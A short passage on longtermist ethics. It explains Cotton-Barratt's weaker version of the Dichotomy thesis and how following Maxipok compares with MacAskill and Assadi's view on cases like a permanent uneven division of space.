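Cotton-Barratt also suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy. Most things people could lock in that would predictably take humanity away from the best futures might leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have achieved. They would then be existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. Cotton-Barratt accepts some exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a group that uses its half well and another that doesn't.

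On this weaker view, Maxipok would still require people to stop a selfish dictator from permanently taking nearly everything. The two sides would disagree more about less extreme cases. If a treaty permanently gave half of space to a few wasteful governments, a follower of Maxipok might accept the result, while MacAskill and Assadi would want to negotiate a better division before anyone signed.
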